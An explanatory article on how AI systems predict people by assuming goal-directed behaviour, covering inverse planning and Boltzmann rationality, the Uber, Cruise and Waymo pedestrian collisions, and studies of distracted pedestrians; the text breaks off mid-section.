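# What goes wrong when AI systems model other agents as goal-directed by default

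## How a system predicts people from their goals

Goal-directed modelling predicts what someone will do by assuming that they want something and will act sensibly to get it. A driver who sees a woman hurrying towards a bus stop as the bus pulls in assumes that she wants to catch the bus, and uses that to predict her path over the next few seconds. Engineers have built the same reasoning into robots that share a room with people, software that forecasts where pedestrians will walk, and programs that infer what a person wants from what they do.

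Predicting people from their goals works well when they know where they are going, see what is around them and head straight there. It works less well when they are distracted, drunk, very young or mistaken, and it can fail badly when they want something the designer never listed. These failures follow fairly directly from how the prediction is calculated.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the strategy in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent who wants to predict the computer's next move could trace the electricity through its circuits (the *physical stance*) or follow its program step by step (the *design stance*). Neither is practical against a strong chess computer. The opponent's best hope is to work out the best move, given the rules and the position, and assume the computer will play it. Dennett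 calls this the *intentional stance*. The opponent treats the machine as an agent with goals and information, and can leave open whether it really has any.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett's rule is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward when circumstances demand it.

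An observer can predict a lot about what people will do from a little information about their goals. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the phone, and a listener can tell from her half of the conversation that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian physicist who could track every particle might make the same prediction, but only after calculating every junction and near-collision on the way.

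### The standard formula

To predict people from their goals, a system has to express goals and choices in numbers. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving a score to each state or action. For example, a person walking to a door might lose one point per metre until she reaches it. The *value* of an action is the total score she can expect if she takes that action now and acts well afterwards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation.

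An agent with perfect judgement would always take the action with the highest value. People don't, so most of these models add some slack, usually with the Boltzmann (or noisy-rational) formula:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

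*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959, and *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular model of its kind for inferring rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews two justifications for it. One is that, among all the probability distributions that match certain facts about a person's observed behaviour, this one adds the least further assumption. The other assumes that finding the best option takes energy, and that people stop before using enough to be sure they have found it.

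The formula also assigns lower probabilities to worse mistakes, so it treats small detours as common and ruinous errors as almost impossible. That is reasonable when predicting which of two routes someone will take to the station, but much less so when predicting whether someone will step in front of a car, because people do make that mistake even though few are more serious.

### A walker ten metres from a door

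*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a version simple enough to work by hand, designed for a small drone that has to fly around a walking person. The value of a step is minus the total distance the person walks if she takes that step and then goes straight to her goal.

Suppose a walker stands 10 m from a door and can step 1 m forward, left, right or back. A forward step leaves 9 m to go, for a total of 10 m. A step to the left leaves √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05 m, for a total of 11.05 m. A step back makes the total 12 m. Putting those values into the formula gives these probabilities:

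| Step | Value | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −10 | 25% | 79% | 99% |
| Left | −11.05 | 25% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Right | −11.05 | 25% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Back | −12 | 25% | 1.4% | 0.005% |

So the same sideways step is unsurprising at β = 2 but rare at β = 5. The value of β also depends on the units of distance. A walker with β = 2 when distances are in metres has β = 0.02 when they are in centimetres, so a β from one system is little help in interpreting another.

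Usually nobody tells the system what the goal is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, recover it by running the planning model in reverse. *Inverse planning* means working back from observed actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them, and the tool for it is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the walker moves. The middle term comes from the Boltzmann formula. To forecast the next step, the system makes a forecast for each goal, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by its goal's current probability.

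In a simple case, the walker has two possible destinations, the door 10 m ahead and a kiosk 10 m to the right. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and β is 2. If she steps forward, the method correctly raises the door's probability to 89%, because a forward step has a 79% chance if she is heading for the door and only a 10% chance if she is heading for the kiosk.

Now suppose that she is going to a café 10 m to her left, and that the designer left the café out of the *goal set*, the list of destinations the model allows. She steps left. The model gives that step a 10% chance if she is heading to the door and a 1.4% chance if she is heading to the kiosk, since it would take her backwards. The probability that she is heading to the door therefore rises to 87%. It rises to 97% after a second step left and above 99% after a third. The model then gives a 74% chance that her next step will be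 forward, towards the door, and only about 6% to the step she is about to take, which is another one to the left.

The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, and of those, the door fits the steps best, though poorly. Three steps to the left have a probability of roughly 1 in 1,900 for a walker heading to the door and about 1 in 330,000 for one heading to the kiosk. The rule keeps the ratio between those two numbers but discards the fact that both are tiny. A system can retain that fact, for instance by re-estimating β as it watches. A higher β makes the problem worse. At β = 5, a single step to the left is enough to put the door at 99%. If the café had been on the list, one step at β = 2 would have given it 88%.

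### Learning what someone wants

The walker's model chooses from a short list of places, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, tries to infer the reward function itself. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and the assumption that the behaviour is optimal has caused problems ever since. The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour the method learns from. An IRL method has to assume a behavioural model, meaning an account of how the demonstrator's wants turn into actions, because otherwise any behaviour could be consistent with any wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes IRL as inverting this model, and lists Boltzmann rationality among the most common behavioural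 models.

Psychologists use a broader term, *theory of mind*, for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and use them to predict what others will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978), writing about chimpanzees, called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Inverse planning is one way to give a machine a theory of mind, though a fairly limited one.

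Recent systems use this approach. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues infer the destinations of simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and walk near-shortest paths to them. Some pedestrians wrongly believe that an open place is closed and go elsewhere. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot building something alongside a person uses a language model for the likelihood term in Bayes' rule. For each target the person might have in mind, the language model generates plausible actions and compares them with what the person has done.

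### Why the assumption is the default

Researchers know that people are not this rational. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) call the assumption false in fundamental ways. They explain that researchers still use it because it gives algorithms that scale up and predictions that generalise, and until recently no account of human irrationality offered both. The main alternative is imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to recorded behaviour. That works when there are plenty of recordings and the new situation resembles the old ones. But if a fence is put across a square, a thousand recorded paths through the middle are not much help in predicting how people will cross it, whereas a goal-directed model only has to recompute the shortest way to the door. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most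 succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

Doering and colleagues compared their own neural network, which they trained on 2,040 simulated walks, with a plain inverse planner that needed only a count of each walker's past destinations and a setting for β. With half the path in view, the planner picked the right destination out of 24 in 35% of cases and the network in 36%. With the whole path in view, the planner reached 93% and the network 56%. The comparison favors the planner, because the simulated pedestrians walk just as the planner assumes, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the assumption helps. Where the assumption holds, a designer can skip most of the data collection.

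It is less clear how well a goal-based model predicts people when its assumptions about them are wrong. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019; HRI is human–robot interaction) compared a goal-based model with black-box learned models in a driving task with a simulated human. Its results suggest that a perfectly accurate goal-based model would need fewer examples. The goal-based model also transferred better to a new system, even when the human behaved very differently than in training, and it gave useful predictions when its assumptions were wrong. This robustness was partly luck, because its wrong predictions happened to combine well with a planner that looked only a short way ahead. The paper also warns that the departures from rationality it tested may not resemble those of real people.

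### Four ways the prediction fails

Dennett observed that when someone does not do what we predicted, we first suppose that they lacked some information or cared about something else, and only then doubt their rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) disagrees. If the boy at a lemonade stand hands back too little change, we first assume that he is not very good at sums yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. Stich seems right about the boy, and the disagreement is useful for machines too, because it separates errors about what people want, what they know and how well they reason. A goal-directed prediction can also be wrong about people's bodies.

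The person's goal may not be on the system's list, as with the café. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Their simplest model allows her one fixed goal, so it can account for the turn only with a low β, which treats her movements as very noisy. A second version allows her goal to change. A third allows an errand along the way, such as posting a letter, after which she would have reason to run back. Richer lists help, but someone still has to write them, and Doering and colleagues state that their framework does not learn goals outside its predefined set. Fisac and colleagues describe a closely related failure, in which the person steers around an obstacle that the robot has not detected.

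The system can also mispredict a person who has not noticed something or believes something false. The standard model computes values from the actual state of the world, but people act on what they believe about it. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a driver on a road with two patches of ice, each of which makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The best route avoids both. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. Both have the same goals as a driver who avoids the ice, and they plan well around what they have noticed.

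A person can also have all the relevant facts and still plan or decide badly. Stich imagines an astronaut whose on-board computer is down, who miscalculates a control setting by hand and sends the craft into a spin. That mistake may be a one-off, but other planning errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* includes simulated people who give too little weight to the future, and others who are too optimistic about how their actions will turn out. No setting of β can reproduce their errors, because they consistently lean in one direction.

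Finally, the body may not carry out the plan. A drunk man aims for the door and lurches to the left. β describes this failure better than the other three because his errors do scatter, but it still describes them only roughly. The Boltzmann formula makes a lurch less likely when there is traffic on that side, since lurching would then be more dangerous, but traffic doesn't improve his balance.

All four are cases of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the model of behaviour that a method assumes and how the behaviour really arises. In all four the person normally still has a goal, so turning β down, which makes the predicted behaviour more random, is a crude remedy. Suppose a woman is crossing a road while reading her phone and has not noticed a car. A model that heavily penalises collisions predicts that she will stop. With β near zero, it predicts that she is about as likely to go left,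 right or backwards as to carry on. She will almost certainly carry on at the same pace and in the same direction, and a model that accounted for her not noticing the car could have predicted this with confidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that noisy rationality does not cover all the ways in which people fail to act optimally.

We can now define three everyday words fairly exactly. A *distracted* person has failed to notice something that matters, though their goal and planning may be ordinary. (Someone with a false belief fails at the same point, but "mistaken" describes them better.) An *impaired* person decides badly or moves in ways they did not intend, often both, because of drink, drugs, illness or exhaustion. *Atypical* behaviour serves a goal that the designer did not list, though it may make sense to the person doing it. The words overlap, and any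 of them can apply to a small child at different moments on the same walk. All three can apply at once to a drunk man crawling in the road to look for his keys, since he is impaired by drink, has not noticed the car behind him, and may be pursuing a goal the designer did not list.

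## The Tempe crash of 2018 and later collisions with unexpected pedestrians

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an experimental driving system in the car on public roads, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then on but never slowed the car for her.

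The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out, moment by moment, how the software classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go.

### How the software predicted paths

The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then generated possible paths for the object from the typical goal of its class and from its tracking history (the positions already recorded for it). For example, the system generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane.

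In the café example, the walker's model failed because its list of destinations was missing one. Uber's list of goals depended on the object's class, and was empty for some classes. Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The system treated them as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians also had no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk.

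Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, reported this for Bloomberg when the investigators' documents came out. The headline is nearly right, because the software could not assign the pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that she would cross there by extending her observed speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting her and kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

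That condition mattered because the system was also designed to stop using an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class, so it had no past positions to use in predicting where the object was heading. A woman walking beside a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and the system kept changing her class.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling north at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking east, from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The NTSB's timeline, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

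| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
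| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system switched between two wrong forecasts. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it lost her tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the system combined the new history with the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles, which was to follow the lane. She was walking across the lanes, so that forecast was wrong by about 90 degrees.

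At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected that the object was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right, so the planned path led towards where she was about to be. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

A correct forecast could have prevented the crash, though only just, as late as 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. The car was then roughly 158 feet away, and stopping from that speed takes about 137 feet within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, ignoring any delay in the brakes themselves. A correct forecast at 3.9 seconds would have left 243 feet.

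### What the drugs explain

Tests on Herzberg's blood found no alcohol but 2.126 micrograms of methamphetamine per millilitre. The NTSB said this level strongly indicates impairment and chronic misuse. The car's headlights would have been visible to her when she began to cross the lanes, and video shows her looking over her shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her. The investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed that it would brake. They concluded that her decision to cross was "possibly due to diminished perception and judgment resulting from drug use".

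Drugs may therefore explain why Herzberg walked out in front of a car, but not the errors in the software's forecast, which would have been the same for a sober person who had misjudged the gap. The software had no model of how an impaired person walks, but it didn't need one here, because the records show nothing odd about how she was walking. In the terms defined earlier, she was probably impaired, but the prediction failed because her behaviour was atypical, in the narrow sense that the designers had not listed crossing there as a goal.

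The pedestrian's crossing was otherwise not unusual. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and the median had X-shaped brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs beside it prohibited crossing. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had trained the operators to watch for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software had no goal that it could assign to a jaywalking pedestrian.

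### How much the missing goal explains

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the prediction, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last long look down lasted from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her more slowly.

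The list of contributing factors begins with Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and also includes Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In the findings, the software's inability to predict her path is a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed. That seems fair for a system still in development, where mistakes are expected and the operator is there to catch them.

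The braking rules made things worse. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g (70% of the acceleration due to gravity), or increasing the braking faster than a set rate, the system treated the situation as an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second to give itself time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. If the hazard was still there after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

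So when the system correctly predicted that Herzberg would be in the car's path, only 1.2 seconds before impact, the forecast achieved almost nothing. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that the system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The failures of the braking rule and the forecasts were therefore linked. Engineers who don't trust a system's hazard predictions have a reason to restrict its braking, which removes protection against the hazards it recognises late.

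The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

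Volvo's simulation was a favourable test because it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's standard equipment would probably have saved Herzberg or reduced the impact, whatever Uber's software predicted.

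The system assigned the pedestrian no goal. This was the first of several failures, and an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes would probably have made up for it. For more than four seconds after detecting her, the system never predicted that she would cross the car's path. For about the first three of those seconds, the car could still have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits.

The most basic mistake in Uber's software was to predict that an object would definitely stay still if the software had not assigned it a goal. It did much the same when a vehicle or bicycle had lost its tracking history. When a system doesn't know what someone wants, its forecast should get wider, because the person could go in several directions. The walker's model from the previous section does this at β = 0, where every step is equally likely. A car can ignore an object that will certainly stay where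 it is, so Uber's forecast removed a reason to slow down for an unknown object two lanes away that might walk into the road. Some later systems instead work out how far a person could get in the time available, whatever they want.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, its software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road midblock. The system also kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, so a woman classified first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle would still have a track leading across the road.

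Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It retuned its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. According to Uber, removing the delay did not increase false alarms at the new top speed of 25 mph, but the system might still produce them at 45 mph.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, from about 290 feet, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

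Uber's simulation is good evidence that the new software would have handled Herzberg's crossing, but weaker evidence that the new goal made the difference. The simulated system recognised her as a pedestrian almost at once, which the original never did. Even under the old rules, the software could predict a crossing path from a pedestrian's observed velocity if it recognised her consistently. Better classification, the retained history and the new goal would all have helped, and the simulation does not separate their effects. Keeping the history looks like the more general fix because it helps with any moving object the software has trouble classifying, whereas adding a goal helps only with behaviour that someone has anticipated.

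### A woman thrown into a robotaxi's path

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after a human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck her and threw her into the taxi's path. Nobody would have included that movement in a list of what a pedestrian might do. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out what the car had done. Cruise (2024) released their findings with much of the technical detail blacked out, but readers can still follow the main predictions.

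Cruise predicted movement with a deep-learning model that took in the motion of tracked objects and the surrounding scene. The released text doesn't mention assigning a typical goal to each class of object, as Uber's system did. Both vehicles set off on a green light. The woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. At first, the software correctly predicted that she would clear the taxi's lane before it arrived.

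In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the inquiry's timelines. He pointed out that the car, acting on that forecast, accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane, from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph in 2.6 seconds. California's rules, he notes, require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car's behaviour was safe only as long as she kept going, and Koopman imagines that she might instead have noticed the Nissan and sensibly run back to the pavement, straight across the taxi's path.

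Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently waving to the oncoming drivers. By then the taxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not predict a collision between them. According to Exponent, it checked whether either path would conflict with the taxi's planned route, but not whether the paths would conflict with each other. When the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, the software was still predicting that neither of them would enter the taxi's lane.

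After the Nissan hit her, the woman's path had nothing to do with what she wanted, so a better account of her goals, attention or planning would not have helped to predict it. It might have helped to compare two forecasts the car already had, or to slow down because someone was standing in live traffic a few feet away. Exponent listed the car's "lack of anticipation" that she might come back into its lane as a contributing factor.

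Experts disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that she landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and that a braking command at that moment would have been just early enough to prevent contact. The actual command came about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds before she landed in the lane. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and Koopman seems right that the car had time to stop.

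Exponent's argument about human drivers is stronger. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then need just over a second to brake from that speed, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. This is a fair defence against blame, but it does less to defend the prediction system, because computer drivers are supposed to react faster than people.

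The software also tracked and classified her only intermittently after the Nissan struck her, and it braked for an unidentified object occupying the road. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The taxi stopped for a fraction of a second, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Koopman describes the car as acting as if it had forgotten that a pedestrian was nearby. The Tempe software had also recorded where a person was and then failed to use that information, although the mechanisms differed. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" to describe tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact. The software may well have been unable to follow exactly how she tumbled, but keeping a record that she had to be nearby was a much easier task and would have been enough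 to keep the car from driving on.

### Two children and Waymo's cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child it had had no opportunity to track. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was heading north at 17 mph, past a queue of cars facing the other way. A nine-year-old got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked and hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost made it across. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

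The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the SUV as double-parked in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), while the NTSB describes it as stopped in a queue at a stop sign. Both agencies say the child came out from behind a vehicle that hid her, which is the detail that matters for prediction.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates, using its model of human driving, that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. These figures strongly suggest that the car reacted well, and a collision at under 6 mph is much less likely to cause a serious injury.

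But the comparison starts when the child appeared, with the car already doing 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before then, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The car could not have predicted the child's path while she was hidden, but predicting that a child might run into that street required no information about any particular child.

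A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds' driving at 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it in the same distance from just under 16 mph. On Waymo's own rounded figures, then, a car still travelling at the school-zone limit would have stopped just short of her. This doesn't show that the car broke a rule. When the NTSB released its preliminary account in March 2026, every aspect of the crash was still under investigation.

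The other child was two years old, and the car did not touch her. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley Crosswalk*, reports both sides' accounts of the incident, which happened in San Francisco in late August. Ben Fisher was crossing a street with his daughter when she fell. He said a Waymo waiting at a stop sign started to move into the junction just as she stumbled, and he rushed forward with her pushchair to get between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher believes she could easily have been killed.

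Waymo said that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the pushchair in front of it. Fisher recalled the car signalling that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would. Both accounts have the car stopping, but they differ on when. Only the car's records could settle that, and they might also show why it had set off. One guess is that it predicted the pair would be clear of the crosswalk by the time it got there, which is a reasonable expectation for an adult but less so for a two-year-old. The incident is better evidence of a different problem, since a parent with a second to decide could not predict what the car would do. Waymo said that it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people around them.

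### Injury rates and school buses

Incidents like these are a poor guide to how safe robotaxis are overall, because they leave out the miles on which nothing went wrong. A fairer measure is injury crashes per mile, compared with the rate for human drivers. By that measure, robotaxis could be safer than people even if they occasionally hit someone a human driver would have avoided.

An overall injury rate is weak evidence about how a system handles pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, though. The rate combines every kind of crash, so a system could be much better than human drivers at avoiding common ones, such as running into the car in front, and still be no better when someone behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Some measures of severity also leave out pedestrians. A graph on Waymo's safety page shows the share of its collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph,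 but it excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Rare events also take a long time to show up. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the October 2023 collision, the first in which one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian. A longer record is a better basis for judgement, but the relevant facts for this question are how often a company's cars met someone who fell, ran out or wandered into the road, and what happened each time.

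Federal regulators have meanwhile been looking at encounters with stopped school buses, where the law doesn't leave drivers to predict whether someone will cross. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop too, whether or not they can see a child, because small children are hard to see and hard to predict. A car that drives past because nobody seems to be crossing is acting on a prediction instead of following the rule.

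Investigators had documented Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a new query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency wants to know whether the fix worked. Waymo had said the corrected software was fully in place by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

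## What studies of distracted and impaired pedestrians show

A goal-directed model of a pedestrian usually starts with someone who watches the traffic, waits for a safe gap and walks straight across. Traffic researchers have observed tens of thousands of people crossing real roads, and many of those people don't behave that way. Some of the differences are regular enough for a prediction system to use. Others look random, and a few depend on things an observer can't see.

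### Texting, talking and listening

*Impact of social and technological distraction on pedestrian crossing behaviour* (Thompson, Rivara and colleagues, 2012) reports how 1,102 people crossed that summer at the 20 Seattle intersections with the most pedestrian injuries. Each observer carried a timer that vibrated once a minute. At each vibration, the observer wrote down what the next person to reach the kerb did, and so could not pick out people who looked distracted or reckless.

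Only 26% of the pedestrians used the crosswalk, obeyed the signal and looked both ways before stepping out. Sixty-five percent did not visibly turn their heads left and right, many of them presumably because they trusted the signal. Pedestrians who looked both ways were more likely to be crossing against it.

About 30% of the pedestrians were using a device or busy with something else, such as a child or a pet, and 12% were talking to a companion. The table compares the main activities with undistracted walking, adjusted for age and sex. An undistracted person took 10.4 seconds on average to cross, and the average road had 3.4 lanes.

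| Activity | Share of pedestrians | Crossing time | Odds of not looking both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 7.3% | 1.87 s longer | 4.0 times as high |
| Call on a handheld phone | 6.2% | 0.75 s longer | No clear difference |
| Call on a hands-free phone | 1.8% | 1.29 s longer | No clear difference |
| Listening to music | 11.2% | 0.54 s shorter | 1.7 times as high |
| Talking to a companion | 12.1% | 0.65 s longer | 1.7 times as high |

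If 65% of other pedestrians fail to look both ways, odds four times as high mean that about 88% of texters fail to. That doesn't make texters four times as likely not to look, which would put the figure above 100%.

In Seattle, texting had no clear link with crossing outside the crosswalk or against the signal. The observers saw only 46 people cross outside a crosswalk, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the texters seem to have taken the normal route, but slowly and without checking for traffic.

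Experiments mostly show that texting is more dangerous for pedestrians than talking on the phone or listening to music. BMJ's *Findings show higher rates of 'near misses'* summarises a meta-analysis by Simmons and colleagues (2020), which pooled 14 studies with 872 participants. People who were texting looked left and right significantly less often and had moderately more collisions and near misses. People on a call took slightly longer to start crossing and missed slightly more chances to cross safely. Listening to music made no measurable difference. The researchers warned that many of the studies had quality problems.

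Single experiments can give quite different results, particularly for music. The psychologist David Schwebel asked students to cross a virtual two-lane road ten times each. According to Inside Science, undistracted students failed to get across 6% of the time, students on a call 12% and texting students 25%. Students listening to music did worst, and virtual cars hit them on one crossing in three. Schwebel guesses that pedestrians use the sound of approaching cars to judge when it is safe to cross. That is plausible, but the pooled result gives some reason to doubt that music is more dangerous than texting.

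Distraction also affects when people set off. *The incidence of pedestrian distraction at urban intersections* (Violano, Roney and Bechtel, 2015) describes another virtual-road experiment, in which people browsing the internet on a phone let safe gaps in traffic go by. When they did take a gap, they waited longer than necessary before stepping out, and then took longer to cross. A system that expects people to go as soon as the road is clear could therefore predict a distracted person's route correctly but get the timing wrong by a second or more. A late start is also more dangerous than it looks, because the gap shrinks while the person waits.

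*Texting while walking puts pedestrians in danger* (University of British Columbia, 2024) describes the university's analysis of real encounters between pedestrians and vehicles on busy streets. Distracted pedestrians adjusted their path or speed less often when a vehicle came close, and distraction could make near misses 45% more severe. This is probably the most important phone finding for driverless cars, because a system that expects pedestrians to act sensibly will rely on them to slow down or step aside.

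### How much it helps to know that someone is distracted

In the largest of these studies, *Validity across four common street-crossing distraction indicators to predict pedestrian safety* (2024), Ning, Xie and colleagues analysed 240 hours of video of 25,436 adults crossing at 20 intersections in Changsha, China. About 34% of them were distracted. Roughly 20% were talking to other pedestrians, 11% were using a phone, and 2% were eating, drinking or smoking. The researchers counted a near-crash whenever the pedestrian or a vehicle had to act suddenly to avoid a collision.

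The researchers first predicted near-crashes from nine facts, including the person's age and sex, the width of the road and whether the person had run a red light, and then added the length of the person's longest distraction. They measured the improvement with Harrell's C, which is the chance that the predictions rank a pedestrian who had a near-crash as riskier than one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect.

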